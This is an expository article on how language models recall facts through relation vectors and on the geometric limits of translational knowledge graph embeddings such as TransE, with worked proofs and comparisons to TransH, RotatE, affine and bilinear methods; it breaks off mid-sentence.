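# Relation vectors in language models and the limits of translational knowledge embeddings

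## Facts, relations and how a language model recalls them

A relation vector is a list of numbers that researchers take from inside a language model to represent one relation, such as "capital of". When they add it to the model's internal state, or insert it there, the model answers according to that relation. Given Poland and the "capital of" vector, for example, it produces Warsaw. A similar, older idea is knowledge graph embedding, a family of methods that represent each entity in a database as a vector and each relation as an operation on vectors, so that true facts score higher than false ones. The simplest such operation, translation, adds one fixed vector per relation. Research on knowledge graphs has established which relations translation cannot represent, and they are common in ordinary text. Finding out whether a language model recalls facts by such simple operations therefore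 requires both geometric analysis and experiments.

### Triples and types of relation

Both fields write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Poland, capital, Warsaw). Order matters, since (Warsaw, capital, Poland) is false. A knowledge graph is a large collection of these triples. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced the translation method and tested it on FB15k, a subset of the public database Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. It also sorted those relations by how many objects a subject tends to have and how many subjects an object tends to have.

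| Type | Objects per subject | Subjects per object | Example | Share of FB15k relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | one | one | (Poland, capital, Warsaw) | 26.2% |
| One-to-many | several | one | (Apple, developed, iPhone) | 22.7% |
| Many-to-one | one | several | (The Trial, written by, Kafka) | 28.3% |
| Many-to-many | several | several | (Anthony LaPaglia, performed in, Lantana) | 22.8% |

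The Apple and Kafka examples come from *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which points out that reversing a many-to-one relation turns a prompt with one right answer, such as "The Trial was written by", into one with several, such as "Kafka has written".

The labels describe averages. Bordes and colleagues counted a side as "one" if its average in the data was below 1.5, so they labeled a relation with 1.2 subjects per object and 3.2 objects per subject one-to-many. Even "capital" is only roughly one-to-one. South Africa has three capitals, and Kraków was Poland's capital before Warsaw, but a bare triple leaves out the dates.

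The count matters because a function can map many inputs to one output but cannot map one input to two outputs. A procedure that computes a single object from a subject and a relation can therefore in principle handle "written by", but it cannot give a correct result for "developed", which can link one subject to several objects. In FB15k, 45.5% of the relations have several objects per subject.

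Relations also differ in what one fact implies about others. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, give the definitions that the field uses, where r(x, y) means that relation r holds from x to y:

- A relation is symmetric if r(x, y) implies r(y, x). Marriage is symmetric, and so is "is a sibling of". If r(x, y) instead rules out r(y, x), as with "is a child of", the relation is antisymmetric.
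- Relation r₁ is the inverse of r₂ if r₂(x, y) implies r₁(y, x). "Child of" is the inverse of "parent of", and "capital of" runs from Warsaw to Poland where "capital" runs from Poland to Warsaw.
- Relation r₁ is composed of r₂ and r₃ if r₂(x, y) and r₃(y, z) together imply r₁(x, z). The standard example is that my mother's husband is my father (which also shows that real families keep such rules only approximately).

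A relation can have one of these properties as well as one of the four types in the table. For example, "is a sibling of" is both symmetric and many-to-many. These properties are not rare. Sun and colleagues cite a count by Toutanova and Chen in which almost 81% of FB15k's test triples follow from another triple that links the same two entities, in the same or the opposite direction.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

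Nothing in a language model is labelled "subject" or "relation". The model receives text, say "The capital of Poland is", and produces a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which keep one vector per token and revise it layer by layer. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector xᵢ for token i changes at layer ℓ like this:

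xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

Here aᵢ is the output of the layer's attention part and mᵢ the output of its feed-forward part, or MLP. The layer adds both to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They note that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens, and it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. Many attention heads work in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the current token's vector. For a given set of weights, a head therefore adds a matrix times the vector at "Poland" to the current token's vector. This gives some reason to expect that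 simple operations could describe recall, but doesn't guarantee it, because the weights depend on the text and the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately, applies a non-linear function.

After the last layer, the output layer compares the final token's vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Researchers often apply the same step to a vector from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest. The results are approximate, and least reliable in the early layers.

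Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token of a name can draw on the whole name. One model's tokenizer, for instance, splits "Pietro Mennea" into four tokens. Studies of recall therefore use the vector at the last token of the subject's name, at a stated layer, as the subject representation. Word order also affects what this vector can contain. The vector at "Poland" may contain traces of "capital of" in "The capital of Poland is", but not in "Poland's capital is", where the relation comes after the name. Most of these studies score only the first token of the object, so "Wash" counts as a correct start to "Washington".

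### Recall in three steps

Most later work on recall starts from the account that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly.

Early layers first add information about the subject to its vector. Geva and colleagues took the 50 words that scored highest for the vector and measured what share of them occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the words included Marvel, Ultron, Tony and Stark, although no question about any of them had been asked yet. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward parts cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

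Information about the relation then reaches the last token, followed by information about the subject. To establish this order, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a window of layers. Blocking the relation words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, regardless of which came first in the sentence.

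Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update to the last token had the model's eventual answer as its top word. Before that update, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's vector favoured, so attention did more than copy the subject's top-ranked word. Some of the knowledge seems to be stored in the attention heads themselves, since a head's own matrix linked the subject's name to the answer in 30.2% of these cases for GPT-2 and 39.3% for GPT-J.

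Almost a third of the prompts showed no such extraction, and both models are now very old, but later work supports the broad outline. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two active sites in every language model tested: early layers at the subject's tokens and middle-to-late layers at the last token. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, confirmed the order of events in four newer models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters by swapping vectors between prompts. For example, the last-token vector in a prompt asking for the capital of France can be replaced, at one layer, with the one from a prompt asking for the language of Japan. In the middle layers, the output tends to become "French", because the swap transfers the relation but not the subject. In late layers it becomes "Japanese", because the swap transfers both. The relation began to transfer 10 to 16 layers before the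 subject did. The subject was already available at its own token, where swapping the vector in early and middle layers changed the answer 90–100% of the time. At least for these short fill-in-the-blank prompts, a model represents the relation in a form that can be applied to a different subject.

The details have held up less well. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contribute more at the subject's last token than the feed-forward layers do. One of their tests gave a conflicting result, which they attributed to the test itself, and a blunter intervention then supported the finding. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda showed that some of the model's information about the subject has already spread to the relation's tokens before the last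 token attends to either. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that when the right object depends on a date, the year both changes the subject's vector and acts directly on the last token, and these two effects add up.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) report the results that are hardest to reconcile with the idea of a simple operation on one subject vector. They looked for the smallest set of layers that the subject's tokens must pass through for the model to answer correctly, using 2,000 prompts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. This processing finishes early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, but it takes several layers, which need not be adjacent. For over 80% of the facts, a second, deeper set of layers was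 also sufficient. When they supplied only the finished subject vector and replaced its earlier versions with those of another subject, Llama missed the answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. The last token evidently draws on subject vectors from more than one layer, so a vector from a single layer will often leave out part of what the model uses.

### Three meanings of "subject plus relation"

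The summary "recall decomposes into a subject and a relation" can express at least three claims of different kinds, and people regularly take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The decoding claim is that, for each relation, some simple operation maps the subject's vector to the object. To test it, researchers fit the operation on some subjects, try it on others, and compare the result with guessing, since a relation with only two or three possible objects is easy to get right by luck. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) warn in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that a classifier trained on internal vectors may learn the task by itself, so its results may overstate what the vectors contain. A similar caution applies to identifying the relation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained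 simple classifiers on the outputs of attention heads to identify which of five relations was involved. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Popovič and Färber traced each decision back to particular heads and words, but note that this explains the classifier's decision and leaves open how the model itself computes the answer.

The prediction claim is that the operation gives the same answer as the full model. Faithfulness measures this as the share of new subjects for which the two agree on the top token. Agreement is most informative where the model is wrong, because an operation that merely decodes true facts will disagree with the model there. Hernandez and colleagues, who approximate each relation by a matrix and an added vector, kept only the cases that the model got right, so in their main results agreeing with the model is the same as agreeing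 with the truth. In a side experiment on thousands of facts, they tried to mislead GPT-J by stating a falsehood twice before each question, for example that the capital of England is Oslo. The model ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases, while their operation, applied to the subject's vector at its last mention, ranked it first in 54%. The true answer could therefore often be decoded from that vector even when the model gave a different one.

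The control claim is that changing the subject's vector as the operation prescribes changes the output to match. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues used the operation in reverse to compute what to add to the Miles Davis vector to get "guitar", made the change, and let the model finish its computation. The test succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. For comparison, replacing the subject's vector with that of a real guitarist shows the best result one could hope for, and replacing it with the vector for the word "guitar" shows whether the edit simply inserts the answer.

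Intervention results are also ambiguous, and the spare routes that Hochman and colleagues found make them more so. If blocking one route leaves the answer unchanged, the model may normally use that route but have switched to another when it was blocked. If an intervention succeeds, it may have worked through a route the model doesn't normally use; Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the deeper routes play any part in an undisturbed run. Success at controlling the model's answers also doesn't guarantee success at predicting them. When Hernandez and colleagues tuned their settings for intervention, their edits succeeded more often than their operation matched the model's answer for almost every relation.

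## Relations as translations, and what they cannot represent

For more than a decade, knowledge graph researchers have studied translation, which represents each relation as the addition of one fixed vector. Their models involve no text or transformers. Each entity has a single vector, and the only question is where to place it. Some limits of translation follow from geometry alone, while others depend on how exact the addition has to be.

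### How TransE works

Bordes and colleagues called their method TransE. Every entity has one vector, used both when it is a subject and when it is an object, and every relation has one vector r with the same number of coordinates. Training tries to arrange them so that every true triple satisfies

h + r ≈ t

where h is the subject's vector and t the object's (the letters stand for "head" and "tail"). The score of a triple is the distance ‖h + r − t‖, and a smaller distance means a more plausible triple. The distance can be the ordinary straight-line one, called L2, or the sum of the differences in each coordinate, called L1. To answer "Poland, capital, ?", one adds the "capital" vector to Poland's and lists all entities by their distance from the resulting point.

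Bordes and colleagues chose addition mainly because hierarchies are common in databases. In a family tree drawn with one generation per row, the step from parent to child is always roughly one row down. They also pointed to word vectors trained on plain text, where the step from a country to its capital was similar for different countries although nobody had trained for it.

Training compares each true triple with corrupted ones, in which a random entity replaces either the subject or the object but not both. (Poland, capital, Warsaw) might become (Poland, capital, Kafka). The quantity to minimize is

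L = Σ max(0, γ + ‖h + r − t‖ − ‖h′ + r − t′‖)

summed over the true triples and their corrupted versions (h′, r, t′). A pair adds nothing to the loss once the corrupted triple's distance exceeds the true one's by the margin γ. If γ is 1 and the true triple has distance 0.3, a corrupted triple at 0.9 adds 0.4, and one at 1.5 adds nothing. The loss thus concerns the order of the distances and never requires h + r to equal t. Bordes and colleagues also rescaled every entity vector to length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the loss just by making the vectors longer.

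TransE, with 50 coordinates per vector, ranked the right entity among the top ten of FB15k's 14,951 for 47.1% of test questions. RESCAL, which uses a full matrix for each relation, scored 44.1% with 87.8 million parameters, compared with TransE's 0.81 million. When Bordes and colleagues set all of TransE's relation vectors to zero, so that it could only rank entities by how near they were to the subject, its score fell to 6.3%.

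The table gives these top-ten percentages by relation type, next to those Sun and colleagues got in 2019. They trained TransE with a different loss and gave more weight to corrupted triples that the model still scored as plausible.

| Type of relation | Find the object, 2013 | Find the object, 2019 | Find the subject, 2013 | Find the subject, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 43.7 | 87.9 | 43.7 | 89.4 |
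| One-to-many | 19.7 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 97.2 |
| Many-to-one | 66.7 | 96.4 | 18.2 | 56.7 |
| Many-to-many | 50.0 | 91.0 | 47.2 | 88.0 |

In both years TransE did worst on the "many" side of one-to-many and many-to-one relations. Methods that don't use translation show the same pattern. SME(bilinear), in the 2013 comparison, found 76.0% of the objects of many-to-one relations but only 13.1% of those of one-to-many relations. Questions with several right answers are evidently harder for both kinds of method, even though the scoring removes all other known correct answers from the list before ranking. A better estimate of how much translation lowers accuracy is the gap between TransE's 67.1% in 2019 and the 82.3% that ComplEx, a bilinear method, reached on the same questions.

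Translation also has strengths. If r leads from Poland to Warsaw, −r leads from Warsaw to Poland with exactly the same error, so every relation comes with its inverse. Relations also compose by addition, so following r₂ and then r₃ means adding the two vectors. Sun and colleagues found that TransE slightly outperformed their own method, RotatE, which uses rotations instead of additions, on a small test set. The task was to infer a country's region from a neighbour's in up to three steps.

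### Several objects, or several subjects

The usual argument against translation assumes that h + r = t holds exactly. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Knowlege Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation*, illustrate it with the songs that Michael Jackson published. If the equation holds for both "Billie Jean" and "Thriller", the two songs have the same vector. They concede that TransE does not enforce equality in training, but say "the tendency still exists".

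An error tolerance shows how strong that tendency is. Suppose that a triple counts as true when ‖h + r − t‖ is at most ε, and that h has two correct objects, t₁ and t₂. Both lie within ε of the point h + r, and going from one to the other by way of that point cannot be shorter than going directly, so

‖t₁ − t₂‖ ≤ ‖t₁ − (h + r)‖ + ‖(h + r) − t₂‖ ≤ 2ε

All correct objects of one subject therefore lie within 2ε of one another, for any number of coordinates and either kind of distance.

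The many-to-one case works out the same way, which may be surprising, since a function is free to map many inputs to one output. Adding a fixed vector is a function that never does this. It moves every point by the same step and so preserves all the distances between them. If h₁ and h₂ share the object t, then

‖h₁ − h₂‖ = ‖(h₁ + r − t) − (h₂ + r − t)‖ ≤ 2ε

If adding the "written by" vector to the embedding of any Kafka book must give a point within ε of Kafka, then all his books must lie within 2ε of one another. Likewise, everyone born in New Orleans must lie within 2ε of everyone else born there. In a many-to-many relation, the bound applies both to subjects that share an object and to objects that share a subject.

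How much this matters depends on the size of ε relative to the other distances, because multiplying every vector by ten would also multiply ε by ten and change no ranking. If all entity vectors have length 1, no two are more than 2 apart in straight-line distance, so the bounds would exclude nothing at ε = 1 but would be severe at ε = 0.1.

### How the error spreads to other relations

Within a single relation, the correct objects can lie close together without harm because they are all correct. Their closeness becomes a problem when the same entities appear in other relations, since each entity has only one vector for all of them.

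Let t₁ and t₂ be two objects of the same subject, and let a different relation s link t₁ to o₁ and t₂ to o₂. The path from o₁ to o₂ by way of t₁ + s and t₂ + s has three parts, of at most ε, 2ε and ε, so

‖o₁ − o₂‖ ≤ 4ε

By the same reasoning, the wrong answer o₂ lies within 3ε of t₁ + s, and the right answer may be up to ε away from that point. Each further relation in the chain adds 2ε to the bound on the wrong answer's distance, so the effect weakens with every step.

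Here is an example in two dimensions with ε = 0.1. Poland lies at (0, 0), the relation "has city" is the vector (1, 0), and "stands on", which links a city to its river, is (0, 1). Warsaw is at (1.1, 0) and Wrocław at (0.9, 0), while the Vistula is at (1.2, 1) and the Oder at (0.8, 1). (The example ignores the rule that entity vectors have length 1.)

| Triple | True? | Subject + relation | Object | Distance |
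|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Poland, has city, Warsaw) | yes | (1, 0) | (1.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| (Poland, has city, Wrocław) | yes | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.1 |
| (Warsaw, stands on, Vistula) | yes | (1.1, 1) | (1.2, 1) | 0.1 |
| (Wrocław, stands on, Oder) | yes | (0.9, 1) | (0.8, 1) | 0.1 |
| (Warsaw, stands on, Oder) | no | (1.1, 1) | (0.8, 1) | 0.3 |
| (Wrocław, stands on, Vistula) | no | (0.9, 1) | (1.2, 1) | 0.3 |

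The cities are 0.2 apart and the rivers 0.4, the largest distances that the bounds allow. All six triples are classified correctly with the tolerance, but exact addition would put both cities at (1, 0) and both rivers at (1, 1), so each city would be represented as standing on both rivers.

As more Polish cities are added, a city's own river becomes harder to distinguish from the others. Suppose n cities, each on its own river, are evenly spaced around the circle of radius 0.1 about (1, 0). Each river lies in the matching direction from (1, 1), at a distance of 0.2. Under "stands on", every city is then 0.1 away from its own river and 0.1 × √(5 − 4 cos(360°/n)) away from the next city's river. The second distance is 0.224 for four cities, 0.124 for twelve, and 0.1004 for a hundred, which is less than 0.5% more than the distance to the right river. Other arrangements have the same problem,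 because all the cities have to fit into one small disc.

Adding dimensions reduces the crowding. With 50 coordinates, there are a hundred directions that are all either opposite or at right angles to one another, so a hundred cities can be placed with all their wrong rivers at least 0.224 away. The bounds of 2ε, 3ε and 4ε stay the same, but there is far more room within them. This may partly explain why TransE does better in practice than the two-dimensional picture suggests.

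TransE's loss also works against a small ε. For the river facts to add nothing to the loss, Warsaw's distance from the Oder must exceed its distance from the Vistula by at least γ, and the reverse must hold for Wrocław. Replacing one city with the other changes any of these distances by at most the gap between the two cities, so adding the two requirements shows that this gap must be at least γ. Bordes and colleagues used γ = 1 on FB15k, so two such cities would have to be at least 1 apart, and at least one of them would be 0.5 or more from the point that "has city" leads to. Training therefore has to compromise between the "has city" facts, which draw the cities together, and the river facts, which push them apart.

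### Relations that hold in both directions

Symmetric relations cause a more serious problem. If h and t are siblings, both h + r − t and t + r − h have length at most ε. Their sum is 2r, since h and t cancel, so

‖r‖ ≤ ε

Every entity x in the database then counts as its own sibling, even a person with no siblings, because the distance from x to x + r is ‖r‖, which is at most ε. Subtracting the two expressions instead of adding them gives 2(h − t), so siblings must also lie within ε of each other, half the distance allowed between two objects of the same subject.

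A single pair that holds both ways is enough to cause this, even if the relation is not symmetric in general. Two writers who influenced each other would make the vector for "influenced by" this short, and every writer would then count as their own influence. The argument also works for longer loops. "Is the day before" is one-to-one and never holds both ways, but it leads from Monday through the week and back to Monday. The seven errors add up to 7r, so ‖r‖ is again at most ε, and every day would count as the day before itself.

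Symmetric relations are also hard to tell apart, since all their vectors are close to zero. If r₂ is the vector for "is married to" and h and t are siblings, then ‖h + r₂ − t‖ is at most 2ε, so siblings score nearly as well as spouses. Sun and colleagues describe the exact case, in which symmetric relations have a zero vector and training pulls the entities they link towards each other. Bordes and colleagues had presented the zero vector as an advantage because it let TransE represent siblings. It suits relations that mean roughly "belongs to the same group". Neighbouring countries, for instance, usually lie in the same region, so giving them similar vectors helps TransE predict a country's region. But siblings have different spouses and jobs, which TransE has to predict from vectors that lie within ε of each other.

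One form of the result does not mention ε at all. Whatever the vectors are,

‖h + r − t‖ + ‖t + r − h‖ ≥ 2‖r‖

so at least one of the two distances on the left is ‖r‖ or more. Since ‖r‖ is the distance that every entity has from itself, at least one of the two siblings will rank themselves as high as the other sibling or higher. No choice of tolerance, loss or number of coordinates can prevent this. A user can of course exclude the entity in the question from the list of answers, but its neighbours will still be crowded together.

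The evidence fits the proof reasonably well. *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning* (2017) tested several methods on artificial relations among 50 entities. All of them did slightly worse on symmetric relations that never link an entity to itself than on other symmetric relations, and TransE's results dropped most. Sun and colleagues compared methods on WN18RR, a set of dictionary relations in which symmetric ones such as "similar to" are common. On the average of 1/rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first, TransE scored 0.226 and RotatE 0.476. On WN18, an older version of the same data, TransE placed the right answer first in only 11.3% of cases but among the top three in 88.8%, so a wrong entity usually ranked just above it. That may well have been the entity in the question, although these figures cannot confirm it.

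Because every entity is equally far from itself, a translation must also link either every entity to itself or none. It therefore cannot represent "employs" correctly, since some people are self-employed and others are not. Wang, Gemulla and Li (2017), in *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models*, used this to prove formally that TransE cannot represent every possible set of facts. They constructed a bilinear model with only two coordinates that ranks one entity's link to itself above another's, and observed that TransE always scores such links equally, however many coordinates it has.

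### When two subjects share one object

Anthony LaPaglia performed in *Lantana* and *Happy Feet*, and Elijah Wood performed in *Happy Feet*. If "performed in" is represented as exact vector addition, Wood must also have performed in *Lantana*, but he did not. Kazemi and Poole (2018) prove the general rule in *SimplE Embedding for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* that if e₁ has a relation with every entity in a set, and e₂ has it with one of them, then e₂ must have it with all of them.

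For TransE this follows directly, because exact addition gives all of LaPaglia's films the same vector. Kazemi and Poole's proof also applies to TransE's successors. TransH and TransR first project each entity in a way that depends on the relation, and the flexible translation of Feng and colleagues only requires h + r to point in the same direction as t. These methods can give the films different vectors, as long as the vectors share a projection or a direction. But to reach *Happy Feet*, Wood's translated vector has to match that shared projection or direction, so it also reaches *Lantana*, which is the same false conclusion that TransE produces.

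Kazemi and Poole derive two more restrictions for relations that hold between every entity and itself. Any such relation must be symmetric and transitive, where transitive means that if the relation holds from x to y and from y to z, it holds from x to z. Two ordinary relations that hold between everyone and themselves are counterexamples, since "is at most as old as" is not symmetric and "lives within a mile of" is not transitive.

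### The reply from the loss function

Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance*, object that these proofs assume a true triple satisfies the equation exactly, which training does not require. Kazemi and Poole write that a true triple "should ideally" do so, and the usual argument about symmetry relies on the same assumption. Nayyeri and colleagues point out that the loss function determines which triples count as true. Depending on the loss, the distance of a true triple may have to be zero, equal to a fixed positive number, at most a fixed number γ₁, or at most a bound that varies from triple to triple, as in TransE's original loss.

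The objection is correct for Kazemi and Poole's rules. If LaPaglia is at 0 on a number line, Wood at 2, *Lantana* at 9 and *Happy Feet* at 11, and "performed in" adds 10 with a tolerance of 1, all four triples are classified correctly. LaPaglia is translated to 10, which is within 1 of both films. Wood is translated to 12, which is within 1 of *Happy Feet* but 3 away from *Lantana*. A translation can also represent "is at most as old as". If ages are scaled to lie between 0 and 2 and the relation adds 1, again with a tolerance of 1, it accepts a pair exactly when the second person is at least as old as the first.

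The *Lantana* problem still limits how clearly a model can reject the false triple. The false triple's error equals Wood's error for *Happy Feet*, minus LaPaglia's for *Happy Feet*, plus LaPaglia's for *Lantana*, so its length is at most 3ε. In one of the losses that Nayyeri and colleagues study, true triples should have a distance of at most γ₁ and false ones a distance of at least γ₂. If γ₂ were more than three times γ₁, no arrangement of vectors could satisfy both conditions for these four triples. In the settings that worked best for TransE on four datasets, γ₂ was between 1.25 and 2.83 times γ₁, so both conditions could still be met, although training tolerates some violations of them.

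Other limits survive the objection in a weaker form, or entirely:

| Limit | With exact addition | With tolerance ε |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that share a subject | have the same vector | lie within 2ε of one another |
| Subjects that share an object | have the same vector | lie within 2ε of one another |
| Sharing one object means sharing all | always | no longer forced, but the false triple's distance is at most 3ε |
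| A relation that links every entity to itself is symmetric and transitive | always | no longer forced |
| A relation that holds both ways | has a zero vector | has a vector no longer than ε and links every entity to itself |
| Links from entities to themselves | all true or all false | all true or all false |

Nayyeri and colleagues accept the last row and prove it themselves. They state that TransE can represent a symmetric relation with a non-zero vector if the tolerance is large enough. Their detailed proof, however, is about relations that are "symmetric and reflexive", meaning that they also link every entity to itself. This agrees with the argument above, so TransE still cannot represent "is a sibling of" or "is married to". Among symmetric relations, it can represent only those that everyone has to themselves, such as "has the same nationality as". Nayyeri and colleagues leave one-to-many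 and many-to-one relations to future work, but suggest that an upper limit on the distance of true triples can ease the problem. It can, for the reasons seen with the cities and rivers, but the 2ε bound still applies.

In experiments, the choice of loss matters less than the theory might suggest. Nayyeri and colleagues raised TransE's top-ten result on FB15k from 47.1% to 87.2% with a loss that uses fixed thresholds. But they also allowed more coordinates and more corrupted triples per true one, and they did not train TransE with the original loss under the same conditions. Sun and colleagues made that comparison on a version of FB15k without inverse relations. TransE's average of 1/rank was 0.306 with the original type of loss and 0.297 with one built around a fixed threshold. Giving more weight to plausible corrupted triples raised both to about 0.333, so the weighting of false examples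 mattered more than the loss formula. Nayyeri and colleagues found a clear benefit from fixed thresholds for TransComplEx, their own variant of TransE, which reached 49.5% in the top ten on the same dataset, compared with 43.8% with the original loss.

On WN18RR, which has many symmetric relations, TransE scored 0.200 with the fixed-threshold loss, about the same as earlier versions. TransComplEx scored 0.389 with the same loss. It still adds a fixed vector, but it reverses the sign of half of an entity's coordinates when the entity is the object. This allows a relation to hold in both directions without its vector being close to zero.

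## Relations as rotations, affine maps and bilinear forms

Several methods replace addition with richer operations, each of which removes some of translation's limits. Below, s and o are the subject and object vectors, and ε is still the largest error allowed for a true triple.

### Projection onto a hyperplane

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*, designed TransH to give an entity a different effective vector in each relation. Each relation has a direction w of length 1 and a translation vector d at right angles to it. TransH first removes the part of every entity vector that lies along w:

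s⊥ = s − (w·s)w  and  o⊥ = o − (w·o)w

Here w·s is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A true triple should then satisfy s⊥ + d ≈ o⊥.

Since the relation ignores differences along w, the objects of one subject can lie far apart in that direction. In the Polish cities example, "has city" can ignore the vertical coordinate. The cities can then lie on a vertical line, any distance apart, and "stands on" can use their heights to map each one to its own river with no error.

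Each relation ignores only one direction, however. Suppose two brothers have the same father and the same birthplace, and these two relations ignore perpendicular directions. The brothers' projections are within 2ε of each other for each relation, so their full vectors are within 2√2ε, or about 2.8ε. Symmetric relations also remain a problem because the operation within the hyperplane is still a translation. TransH can give siblings different vectors, but it still counts everyone as their own sibling. TransH can represent an inverse exactly by keeping w and replacing d with −d, although Sun and colleagues list projection methods as failing on inverses.

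On FB15k, TransH ranked the right entity in the top ten for 64.4% of questions, compared with 47.1% for the original TransE. For the films of a given director, the score rose from 50.5% to 80.2%. Part of the gain came from a change in training. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues corrupted one-to-many triples, they replaced the subject more often than the object, because a random object is more likely to be correct by accident. Without this change, TransH scored 58.5% overall. The better-trained TransE of 2019 also found far more objects of one-to-many relations (67.1%) than TransH had (39.8%), so we can learn little from these scores about how much the projection itself contributes.

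### Rotation

RotatE gives every entity a vector of complex numbers, each of which is a point in a plane. A relation has one angle θₖ for each coordinate k and turns that coordinate about the origin:

oₖ ≈ rₖsₖ, where rₖ = cos θₖ + i sin θₖ

If the relation holds both ways, rotating s gives o and rotating o gives s. Two rotations by θₖ must therefore return the coordinate to its starting value, so θₖ must be 0 or π (half a turn). A rotation by π reverses the coordinate's sign, so spouses can have opposite signs in some coordinates. The rotation moves anyone with a nonzero value in one of those coordinates, so they don't count as their own spouse. Rotations can also represent longer cycles, such as the days of the week, where each seventh of a turn leads to the next day and seven of them lead from Monday back to Monday.

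Trained models learn these angles. In a RotatE model that Sun and colleagues trained on WN18, the angles for "similar to" were all 0 or π, but the angles for "hypernym", which links a word to a more general one, were not. The angles for "hypernym" and its inverse "hyponym" added up to zero or a full turn.

But a rotation still sends each subject to one point and, like translation, preserves distances, so both 2ε bounds remain. A half turn can map two siblings to each other, for example, but with three siblings, Ann, Ben and Cal, the rotation must bring Ann's vector within ε of both Ben's and Cal's. Ben's and Cal's vectors therefore lie within 2ε of each other, and the same holds for every other pair. Ann's rotated vector is then at most 3ε from her original one. If the equation holds exactly, all three siblings have the same vector. This exact result applies to any operation that gives one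 output per subject, as long as each person has a single vector.

When Sun and colleagues trained the methods the same way, RotatE found 71.3% of the objects of one-to-many relations, only slightly more than TransE. ComplEx, which doesn't map each subject to a single output, found 82.3%.

Rotations compose by adding their angles, so their order makes no difference, and the same is true of translations. Both methods therefore represent "mother's husband" and "husband's mother" as the same relation, although the first is usually a person's father and the second is a mother-in-law.

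*Rot-Pro* (Song, Luo and Huang, 2021) adds a projection to the rotation to represent transitive relations such as "is located in". Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so all the places in a chain can share a projection and still have different vectors. However, in this solution the relation holds whenever two places have equal projections, which makes it symmetric. If the equations held exactly, "Warsaw is located in Poland" would imply "Poland is located in Warsaw".

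### Affine maps

An affine relation map multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix W and adds a vector b:

o ≈ Ws + b

Translation is the case where W is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. A rotation is an affine map with b = 0. Applying the map twice gives

W(Ws + b) + b = W²s + Wb + b

For a symmetric relation, applying the map twice must return every s to itself, so W² = I and Wb = −b. If W = I, b must be zero, as for translation. If W = −I, b can be any vector. For example, with one coordinate and b = 10, the map sends a person at 3 to a spouse at 7, and the person at 7 back to 3.

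Affine maps help most with many-to-one relations. When two subjects share an object, their vectors need only satisfy ‖W(s₁ − s₂)‖ ≤ 2ε, and W can map some nonzero differences to zero. Kafka's books can therefore have very different vectors and all map to Kafka. Such a W has no inverse, because the result doesn't identify which book it came from. When W is invertible, the reverse relation is the affine map W⁻¹(o − b).

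Affine maps compose in general, and the order matters. Applying relation 1 and then relation 2 to s gives W₂W₁s + W₂b₁ + b₂. But the map still yields one point per subject, so a subject's correct objects must lie within 2ε of one another, which remains a problem for the three siblings.

### Bilinear forms

A bilinear form takes both entities and computes a score for the pair, which should be high if the triple is true:

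score(s, o) = sᵀMo = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢMᵢⱼoⱼ

This is RESCAL, which Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011) introduced in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*. Each entry Mᵢⱼ weights the product of the subject's coordinate i and the object's coordinate j. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives an example in which such weights express that actors are likely to receive prestigious awards.

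For a given subject, sᵀM is a fixed row of numbers, and an object's score is its dot product with that row. Objects that differ only in directions at right angles to the row get the same score, so several can score equally high however far apart they are, within limits that depend on the rank of M. For example, the three siblings can have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with an M that has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere. Every pair of different siblings then scores 1, and each sibling scores 0 with themselves.

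Since a single number equals its own transpose,

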